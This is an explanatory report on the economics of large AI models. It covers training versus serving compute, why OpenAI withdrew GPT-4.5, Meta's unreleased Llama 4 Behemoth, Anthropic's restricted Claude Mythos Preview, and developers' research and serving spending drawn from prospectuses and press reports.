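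OpenAI could have kept the model on sale at a price that covered its costs. It already charged $150 and withdrew the model anyway, so covering the cost of each token was probably not enough. Either too few customers bought it at that price to justify the effort, or, as the spokesperson's answer to TechCrunch suggests, OpenAI had more valuable uses for the chips.

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on all three tests in the table, at a sixtieth of the price for input and a fifteenth for output. The price gap per answer is smaller because GPT-5 is a reasoning model and, as Willison pointed out, OpenAI charges for its hidden reasoning tokens as output. A 500-token answer from GPT-4.5 cost 7.5 cents in output, the same as 7,500 output tokens from GPT-5. With short inputs, GPT-5 is cheaper unless it writes more than 15 times as many tokens as GPT-4.5 for the same question.

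After GPT-5 came out, users reported in a thread on OpenAI's forum that GPT-4.5 had also disappeared from ChatGPT. One asked OpenAI to keep it, arguing that GPT-5 could not replace it for writing.

### Why GPT-5 took less training compute

OpenAI has not published the size or training compute of either model. In the best-known outside account, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI judged it very likely that GPT-4.5 took more compute to train than GPT-5. That would make GPT-5 an exception, since OpenAI had previously raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation.

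According to Epoch AI, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until 2024. Around September 2024, researchers found new ways to train reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If a developer is spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling pre-training adds $400 million to the bill, while tripling post-training adds only $4 million, so the developer should put its next dollar into post-training.

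The new methods also let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers rather than OpenAI's accounts, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new kind. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI thought GPT-4.5 had actually cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost roughly $500 million. It considered the tenfold saving a rough estimate, based on limited data, that varied from one test to another. In controlled experiments, the gains from reinforcement learning also depended on how good the pre-trained model was, so developers can't keep substituting reinforcement learning for pre-training indefinitely.

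Better returns explain how OpenAI could match GPT-4.5 with a cheaper training run, but not why it didn't spend more. If tripling the spending on either stage helps equally, a $200 million budget is best split evenly between them, for the same reason that Erdil's rule splits a budget evenly at an even exchange rate. In theory, the resulting model would be far better than the $22 million one.

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI could not yet use that much post-training well, because the methods were new and the company needed many experiments to learn how to apply them at a larger scale. It also needed high-quality training tasks, which take time to design and collect. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar point about pre-training in a podcast interview quoted in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. He said developers want to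 be sure they have the right algorithms before they commit a large amount of compute.

Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 would have been harder still. In reinforcement learning, a model practises by writing answers, so the developer has to run it much as it would for customers. If a model costs ten times as much to run, each round of practice costs about ten times as much, and so does each experiment to test the method. The cost of running a large model can therefore limit its training even before release.

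In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Kantrowitz in an interview (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*) that the company used to focus on raw pre-training and think less about how well a model would run, but had come to balance the two over the previous two years. One reason he gave was that reinforcement learning requires running the model. His account is better evidence than any outside estimate that running costs affect what OpenAI trains, though he did not say how much.

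OpenAI was also short of time. Many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and Epoch AI believes GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to make one. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. Pre-training a still larger model would have taken months, followed by post-training. OpenAI instead scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could by August.

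The analysis firm SemiAnalysis also reported that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on base models from the GPT-4o period, according to *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. OpenAI has never confirmed this. If it is true, OpenAI reused pre-training it had already paid for, and GPT-5's new costs were mostly for post-training.

The comparison also depends on what counts as training compute. Epoch AI notes that a larger model can generate training data for a smaller one, and there is no settled rule for whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. If GPT-4.5 produced data for GPT-5, counting GPT-4.5's training compute toward GPT-5's total would reverse the comparison. Research compute almost certainly rose either way, since Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on it at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion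 in 2025, based on projections reported by the news outlet The Information.

### Serving cost, coding and the chip shortage

Serving cost is the simplest explanation for the withdrawal of GPT-4.5, because OpenAI cited cost both at the launch and when it announced the model's removal. It is a weaker explanation for GPT-5's lower training compute. Epoch AI lists lower serving cost as a likely reason for keeping GPT-5 small but says its importance is unclear, because OpenAI could have trained a larger model and distilled it into a fast, cheap one.

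The theory of dividing compute between training and serving strengthens that doubt, because it predicts that heavier demand favours both a smaller model and more training. If serving cost had been OpenAI's only concern, GPT-5 would have been smaller than GPT-4.5 but taken at least as much compute to train. Something else must have held training compute down. One candidate is the cost of running a model during reinforcement learning. Another is the time distillation takes, since GPT-4.5 had been out for only about five months when GPT-5 was released.

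Weak coding results gave OpenAI another reason to change course. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and had considered this "a big disaster". This is an outsider's guess, but GPT-4.5 also did poorly on a public set of coding exercises maintained by the programmer Paul Gauthier. It scored 45%, which Willison compared with 60% for Anthropic's newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and 48% for DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model. Brockman later acknowledged to Kantrowitz that OpenAI had been behind on the messy code of real companies and had become serious about the problem around the middle of 2025.

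GPT-4.5 scored almost twice as high as GPT-4o on Gauthier's exercises, so these results did not show that a larger model was useless for coding. But it scored lower than models with better post-training, and within two months it was beaten by GPT-4.1, which also answered without reasoning first. The coding explanation is therefore close to Epoch AI's. OpenAI needed better coding quickly, and post-training was the faster way to get it.

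The shortage of chips may also have mattered. Transformer reported You's estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly what another hundredfold generation would have required, would take at least 200,000 GPUs and in practice would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible". Another estimate in the article was that OpenAI used 44% of its compute to serve users. On these estimates, the run would have used 250,000 chips and serving 220,000, leaving only 30,000 for all the company's experiments.

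Transformer also gives a figure of 800,000 chips, based on scaling up GPT-4's reported training run a hundredfold. By Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, such a run would use about 2×10^27 FLOP, twice as much as the run that You described. Either number of chips would have been hard to find in early 2025. Only xAI's Memphis site was thought large enough for a 10^27 FLOP run. Other companies would have had to split the work among several data centres, which is less efficient.

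The shortage explains why OpenAI did not train a model far larger than GPT-4.5 in 2025. It is a weaker explanation for why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 when it had fewer chips. If GPT-4.5 took somewhat less than Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP, then by You's figures, repeating that training run would have used at most about a quarter of the chips for three months. OpenAI could probably have done that, but it would have run fewer experiments and had less capacity for customers.

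All of these pressures affected OpenAI within a few months, so we can't tell from its history how much each contributed, but they did reinforce one another. A shortage of chips made a large model more expensive to serve and post-train, and competition in coding made the delay more damaging. Other companies made similar choices, so the causes were probably not peculiar to OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its training compute. xAI took the other course with Grok 4, and Transformer reported that testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5.

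### Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5. In its account of GPT-5, scaling post-training had taken little compute because post-training started so small. But post-training compute was growing, by one estimate, about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute catches up in eight months. Tripling it then takes as much compute as tripling pre-training, so developers have to increase total compute to make further progress. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, made the same argument, saying that scaling pre-training would become worthwhile again once the returns from reasoning fell to the same level.

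Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to have many more chips. It said it might be wrong for several reasons, including shortages of good pre-training text and reinforcement learning tasks, and it thought that a return to the old trend might not last long. In a separate comment to Transformer, You said he did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

OpenAI returned to large-scale pre-training before GPT-6. Brockman told Kantrowitz that a model code-named Spud was a new pre-trained base containing about two years of research. OpenAI released it as GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud”* (2026).

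GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September 2026. OpenAI said that it came from the company's largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that it was OpenAI's first run at that scale and that much of the compute had gone into safety and alignment, but he would not disclose the model's size or architecture.

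By OpenAI's account, the forecast was right, and a rough calculation supports it. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the chips as the company's Grace Blackwell generation. Each can do about 2.5×10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them do about 10^20 operations a second, so they would pass Grok 4's total in about 58 days and reach 10^27 FLOP in about 116. GPT-4.5 probably took less computation than Grok 4.

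It is less clear that OpenAI returned to the old rate of growth. If the record for training compute had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 in July 2025, it would have been about 3.3×10^27 FLOP when Astra came out. At the speed calculated above, a run of that size would take more than a year. Astra's run probably took less time, though OpenAI has not published its length or the exact number of chips. The total also covers reinforcement learning and other post-training, so it is unclear whether the run included 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, which would have come earlier than You expected.

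OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra despite the cost of serving it. Astra launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is eight times GPT-5's original input price and five times its output price, but only a third of GPT-4.5's output price. OpenAI made Astra available to Plus subscribers within days, whereas it had introduced GPT-4.5 with a warning that it might not keep selling it. By October, OpenAI offered GPT-6 as a family of models, and its *A model guide for the GPT‑6 family* (2026) advised customers to choose the model that suited their work.

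OpenAI's pause in record training runs therefore lasted about a year and a half, and the company kept spending on chips throughout. Larger runs may follow. Huang said there were plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for whatever comes after Astra. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that OpenAI was working on a much larger pre-trained model code-named Doug, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

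## Cases: large models held back, from Llama 4 Behemoth to Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI sold access to GPT-4.5 before withdrawing it, but Meta and Anthropic have trained very large models that most customers never got to use. Meta used its model, Llama 4 Behemoth, to teach smaller ones. Anthropic reportedly did the same in 2024 with a model it never released. In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to another large model, Claude Mythos Preview, and two months later it released a cheaper successor to everyone.

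### Llama 4 Behemoth

On 5 April 2025, Meta published the parameters of two mixtures of experts, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. It also previewed a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives their sizes:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | What Meta did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | Published the parameters |
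| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | Published the parameters |
| Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | Used it as a teacher |

Behemoth would have been expensive to serve. It does 17 times as much arithmetic per token as Maverick. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about a terabyte, more than the 640 gigabytes of fast memory in a server with eight H100 chips. Maverick fits in one such server.

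Meta published enough detail to roughly estimate Behemoth's training compute. It used 32,000 chips, each doing 390 trillion operations a second, and its training mixture for Llama 4 had more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, pre-training took about 5×10^25 FLOP, or about 48 days on those chips. That compute is roughly two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and a ninth of its estimate for Grok 3.

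Meta trained Maverick by codistillation, in which the student model learns from the teacher while the teacher is still in pre-training. Behemoth, the teacher, already predicted every token of its own training text, so Meta reused those predictions as targets for Maverick. Meta ran Behemoth separately only on the extra text used to train Maverick. As training went on, Meta adjusted how much Maverick learned from Behemoth's predictions and from the text itself.

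The reuse saved a lot of compute, because running Behemoth over 30 trillion tokens just to produce targets would have taken about 1.7×10^25 FLOP, a third of its pre-training compute. Maverick's pre-training on the same text would take about 3×10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth as much. Busbridge and colleagues had found that a developer gains nothing by training a large teacher for a single student, and Meta's method avoided part of the compute this requires.

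Behemoth was harder to post-train than the smaller models. Meta discarded 95% of its example answers for Behemoth, compared with 50% for the smaller models, to keep only the most useful ones. It also rebuilt its reinforcement learning software to place different models on separate chips, and said this made training about ten times more efficient than in previous generations.

Meta never released Behemoth, even though it had reported that the model beat GPT-4.5 on several maths and science tests. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical paper from January, still lists Behemoth only as a previewed teacher model. *Llama 4*, a set of online notes on the model family, gives a secondhand account that Meta abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly. Meta's announcement does not suggest this.

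If the account is right, serving cost was probably not the main reason Meta held Behemoth back. Meta could have published the model's parameters and left other firms to pay for serving it, as it had with Llama 3.1 405B. Cost may still have raised the standard Behemoth had to meet, because few firms would run a model that needed 17 times as much arithmetic as Maverick unless it was clearly better.

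It is also hard to tell how much the students gained. Meta said codistillation substantially improved Maverick but gave no figures, and outsiders have no version of Maverick trained without Behemoth to compare it with.

### The reports about Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic has traditionally sold its models in three tiers, with Haiku the smallest, Sonnet in the middle and Opus the largest. In 2024 it planned a Claude 3.5 model in each. Willison (2024), in *Wayback Machine*, compared copies of Anthropic's public list of models and found that Claude 3.5 Opus was listed for "later this year" on 8 October but was no longer on the list on 22 October.

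SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model had performed well, according to a passage quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. Anthropic reportedly kept Opus to itself and used it to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both by writing synthetic training data and by helping with reward modelling, which means scoring another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Bloomberg reported that Opus was better than existing models but not by enough to justify the cost of serving it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*.

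The reports are compatible, because a model can scale as its developers expected and still not be worth its price. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those prices, a new Opus would have had to be worth five times as much per token as Sonnet.

Amodei denied that a larger model played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicts the first report. But his denial might cover only the original Sonnet of June 2024, since The Algorithmic Bridge connects the missing Opus to the upgraded version that users nicknamed Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic has published nothing that would settle this, and the only documented facts are that it announced a large model and then dropped it from its plans.

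### Claude Mythos Preview and its cheaper successors

Much more is known about Claude Mythos Preview, partly because Anthropic accidentally left a draft announcement publicly accessible. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that the draft described a new tier that was larger, more capable and more expensive than Opus. Anthropic had already finished training the model. Bojie Li's size estimates, based on the models' factual knowledge, also suggest that the new tier is larger than Opus, though the ranges for the two overlap.

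On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview for general use. Instead, it began Project Glasswing, which let organisations that maintain important software use the model to find and fix security flaws. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover their use.

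That is a small amount of use for a leading model. If participants had spent all the credits on new input, they would have bought 4 trillion tokens, about a fifteenth of what Meta's employees used in one month.

On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview at less than half the price, in two versions called Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, which anyone could buy, comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and attempts to copy the model through distillation. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they flag. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed, only to organisations it had vetted.

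Further price cuts followed in September and November:

| Date in 2026 | Model for general use | Model for vetted organisations | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | none | Mythos Preview | $25 | $125 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | $10 | $50 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | $10 | $50 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $40 |

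The September price looks unchanged, but Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that Anthropic cut the price of cached input (text the model has already processed) by 75%. The cut matters most for software agents. By November, cached input cost $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the price of new input, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the November models also produced tokens up to 30% faster than the previous ones. Extra speed normally costs more, but Anthropic's tokens became both cheaper and faster. Its serving cost had therefore probably fallen, though it may also have accepted a lower margin.

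### Anthropic's reason for the restriction

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, attributes the decision to hold the model back "largely" to its skill at hacking. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic argued that attackers could use the same skill if everyone had access to the model.

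Outside evidence supports the claim about the model's ability. Willison (2026), in *13 posts tagged “claude-mythos”*, reports that the UK's AI Safety Institute tested the model independently and backed Anthropic's account. He also quotes Mozilla, which fixed, in a single Firefox release, 271 flaws it had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's security fixes rose from 20 or 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. It credited its own improved methods as well as better models, so Mythos Preview accounts for only part of the increase.

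Anthropic also said that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for handling dangerous models. The company was therefore using its own judgement. That and the word "largely" mean that commercial considerations may also have played a part.

Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, gave Fortune a matching explanation for the timing of Fable 5's release, saying that the company had more confidence in its safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic was preparing to go public, so her account is evidence of the company's position but doesn't test whether that position is correct.

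### The critics' reasons

The best evidence for the cost explanation comes from Anthropic. According to The Decoder, the company called the model "very expensive for us to serve" in the leaked draft and said it was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic wrote this before it announced the restriction and before critics questioned its motives. However, the document was only a draft, and in it Anthropic also gave the security reason, including the plan to let defenders use the model first.

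Anthropic was also short of chips. Its annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, and customers were finding its services less reliable because it could not add servers fast enough, according to The Information.

In April, Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argued that the main drawback of offering Mythos widely was that Anthropic would be unable to serve other customers. Subscribers were a particular problem because they pay a fixed fee however much they use. By selling to a limited number of rich organisations, Anthropic could charge a high price per token and keep most of its chips for existing models.

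OpenAI made a similar case to its investors in a note sent after the Mythos announcement, saying that its early investment in computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic. Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI blamed the delay on a lack of compute. OpenAI stood to benefit from that explanation and had no inside knowledge of Anthropic's decision.

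Stratechery suggested another motive for restricting access, which has little to do with serving cost. Other developers can distil a model that they can query, so restricting access would protect Anthropic's lead and prices. Anthropic had already accused three Chinese developers of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through fraudulent accounts. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, experts replied that Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few weeks, too short a time to collect the data and train a model on it.

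### Whether the June release separates safety from cost

The timing of the general release on 9 June supports neither explanation over the other, because the safeguards and the lower price arrived together. Anthropic would have waited for safeguards if it was worried about hacking, and for the model to become cheaper to serve if it was worried about cost.

The reason for the price cut is also hard to infer from its size. At the yearly rate that Epoch AI's figures imply, chips get only about 10% better at serving models in two months, but Anthropic cut its price by 60% in that time. It may have made the model smaller or more efficient, or moved it to much better chips. It may also have expected larger batches once more people could use the model, or accepted a lower margin. Anthropic has not published its serving costs, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

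The two versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, have the same parameters and price, and presumably cost about the same per token to serve, yet Anthropic released only Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists that model at the same $8 and $40 as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic still limits it to vetted security and biology researchers. Serving cost can't explain the difference in access, so Anthropic was willing to restrict a model solely because of its dangerous abilities.

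This doesn't fully settle why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic loses few sales by restricting Mythos 5, because ordinary customers can buy Fable 5. They had no such alternative in April, so restricting Mythos Preview could have cost the company much more.

Anthropic gave developers who paid by the token full access to Fable 5 on the first day. Subscribers got it at no extra charge only until 22 June, after which Anthropic planned to make them buy credits until it had "sufficient capacity". The chip shortage was therefore real and affected who could use the model. But Anthropic dealt with it by limiting subscribers, and it could have done the same in April while selling Mythos Preview to any developer at $125 per million output tokens. OpenAI had offered GPT-4.5 to all developers at a higher price, $150.

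Mythos Preview's hacking ability was probably enough to keep it off general sale, and a lack of chips would probably have kept it out of subscriptions anyway. The shortage also made caution less costly, because a company whose chips are already busy gives up little revenue when it holds back a model that needs many of them.

Governments can also restrict a release. After the June launch, Anthropic temporarily suspended access to both new models. It restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations once the US government approved this and lifted export controls on the model.

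### Training decisions and release decisions

In each documented case, the developer had committed most of the training compute before it decided who could use the model. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the restriction and fifteen weeks before it released Fable 5. Anthropic had therefore already used the training compute when it restricted the model, whether it did so for safety or to save chips. During those fifteen weeks, anyone judging the size of Anthropic's models by the ones on general sale would have missed the largest.

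Holding a model back could still affect later training, because an unsold model brings in less money for the next run. A developer can recover some of that money by spreading the cost of a teacher model over all the tokens its students serve, as Meta tried to do with Behemoth. It can also sell to a few customers at a high price and then to everyone once the model is cheaper to run, as Anthropic did with the Mythos line.

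Holding back a large model is risky because the developer's smaller models soon catch up. In a coding test run by the software company Cursor, Claude Opus 5 solved 70% of the tasks at $8.23 a task, while the larger Fable 5 at its highest effort solved 70.5% at $17.32. By November, Claude Opus 5.5 had beaten Fable 5.1, then about ten weeks old, on nearly every test Anthropic published for both. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most everyday work, but it has kept training models for the larger tier, and Fable 5.2 scored higher than Opus 5.5 on most of the same tests.

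Meta also kept pursuing larger models after Behemoth. It rebuilt its AI research, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which Stratechery judged competitive but not as good as the best models. Meta called Muse Spark the first step on its "scaling ladder" and said it was investing in research, training and a new data centre, Hyperion, to support further scaling.

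## Company accounts: spending on training, experiments and serving

Anthropic could afford to keep its largest model off general sale for months and still train a successor. A company's accounts help show how it pays for this, because they separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of developing models.

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver what it has sold. For an AI developer, this is mostly the chips that answer customers' requests, plus smaller items such as customer support. Research and development expense covers the chips used for experiments, data generation and training, as well as researchers' pay. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, so it does not depend on how much a developer spends on training. Under American accounting rules, companies must record research spending when it happens, so a training run lowers profit in the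 quarter of the run, although the model may not bring in money until later.

The available figures vary in reliability. Outside accountants check audited annual statements. The latest quarterly figures in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, are usually unaudited, though investors can sue over false ones. Press reports often repeat figures from leaked documents or from projections made before the year ended, and research groups base estimates on those reports.

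### Final runs within the research budget

The final training runs of released models account for a small share of spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated this share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or roughly $500 million of $5 billion. Their estimates for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

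MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each run:

cost of a run = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For example, Nvidia's H800 chip can do 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. If the chips reach 25% of that speed, a run of 3×10^24 FLOP takes about 3.4 million chip-hours, which cost $6.7 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allowed for 15–35% of peak speed in pre-training and prices of $1.50 to $3. Those ranges put the cost of the same run between $3.6 million and $17 million, so the shares are uncertain too.

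MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a video generator, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the estimated cost of its final runs. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on video. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend less on exploration because they can copy what works elsewhere. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

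If the final training run takes 10% of research compute, tripling it would raise the total by only 20%, although the developer would probably also need larger experiments to prepare for it.

### Research compute against serving

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving, based on December 2025 reports in The Information. The research figure is what Anthropic reportedly spent on training its models. Epoch AI derived the serving figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, treating the other 60% as the cost of serving.

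| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Research share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The two Chinese companies' figures come from their listing documents and are more reliable than Anthropic's. Their research shares are high, as one would expect of developers with few customers.

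The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 allows a partial check of the estimate. It gives revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025, close to the projection. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts compute spending at $2.3 billion for the first half of that year. In the fourth quarter, Anthropic earned about 70 cents for each dollar of compute, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). That ratio implies compute spending of about $3 billion for the quarter. If third-quarter spending fell between the second and fourth quarters' levels, the year's total was between $6.7 billion and $8.3 billion. Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion is therefore plausible, though it may be low. The check covers only the total, not the split.

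OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. It filed a draft prospectus confidentially, and Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in late October that its listing was expected in 2027. The nearest equivalent is an audited statement for 2025 that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). OpenAI spent $34 billion that year against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*).

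*OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) gives more detail from the same leak. Research and development cost OpenAI $19.2 billion, of which it paid $10.6 billion to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power. It also paid Microsoft $6.0 billion that it counted as cost of revenue. capefearadvisors puts this payment at about 81% of all cost of revenue, so the total was about $7.5 billion and the gross margin about 43%.

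If all of those payments to Microsoft were for computing, 64% went to research. The payments are an imperfect guide because OpenAI had other suppliers and also shares revenue with Microsoft. Epoch AI, using other reported figures, estimates that OpenAI's 2025 split was roughly even, after research took the larger share the year before. The research share was probably between half and two thirds.

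### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's filing gives the best public view so far of a leading developer's finances. It first covered the period up to June 2026, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. The 2026 figures are unaudited, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, still warned that the information was incomplete and could change.

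The table combines figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). The compute figures for the first and third quarters follow from the growth rates that Strauss and O'Reilly report.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
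|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | $1.72 | −$567 million |

In early 2025 Anthropic earned only about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, points out that the compute figures include training new models as well as serving customers, so they set only a lower limit on what Anthropic keeps after serving costs. In the second quarter, even if Anthropic had used every chip for serving, it would have had 52% of its revenue left before other direct costs. If serving had still taken 60% of revenue, as Epoch AI assumed for 2025, it would have cost $7.0 billion, more than Anthropic's whole compute bill, so serving had become much cheaper relative to sales.

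The split between research and serving depends heavily on how much cheaper. For the third quarter, plausible assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumed serving cost as a share of revenue | Serving | Left for research | Research share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $6.8 billion | $3.0 billion | 31% |
| 30% | $5.1 billion | $4.7 billion | 48% |
| 20% | $3.4 billion | $6.4 billion | 65% |

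Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. This was about half of the quarter's compute bill. If Anthropic paid a premium of more than about 13%, the premium alone exceeded the operating loss. The company also cited a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

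Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline leasing aircraft, since the payments start when the planes arrive, whether or not the seats are full. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew 144% and its compute costs grew 64%. In the third, revenue grew 47%, after price cuts reduced the increase by about $600 million, and compute costs grew 77%. Because results can change this much between quarters, a single quarter's profit is weak evidence of whether the business can pay for its research.

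### Commitments and growth

By the November amendment, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would take about 23 years to spend that much, so it plainly expects to spend much faster. Parekh lists about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google-designed chips supplied through Broadcom. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes deals for up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX through 2029. Earlier articles gave smaller totals because they counted fewer contracts or came out before the amendment. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts and reported that Anthropic couldn't cancel 70% of it.

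Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. It spent 3.8 times as much in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025, and Parekh reports a 300% rise, or fourfold growth, for the second quarter. Epoch AI's estimate of $433 million for 2023 and an annual rate of about $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026 imply growth of a little over fourfold a year. OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly. Its planned $50 billion for 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

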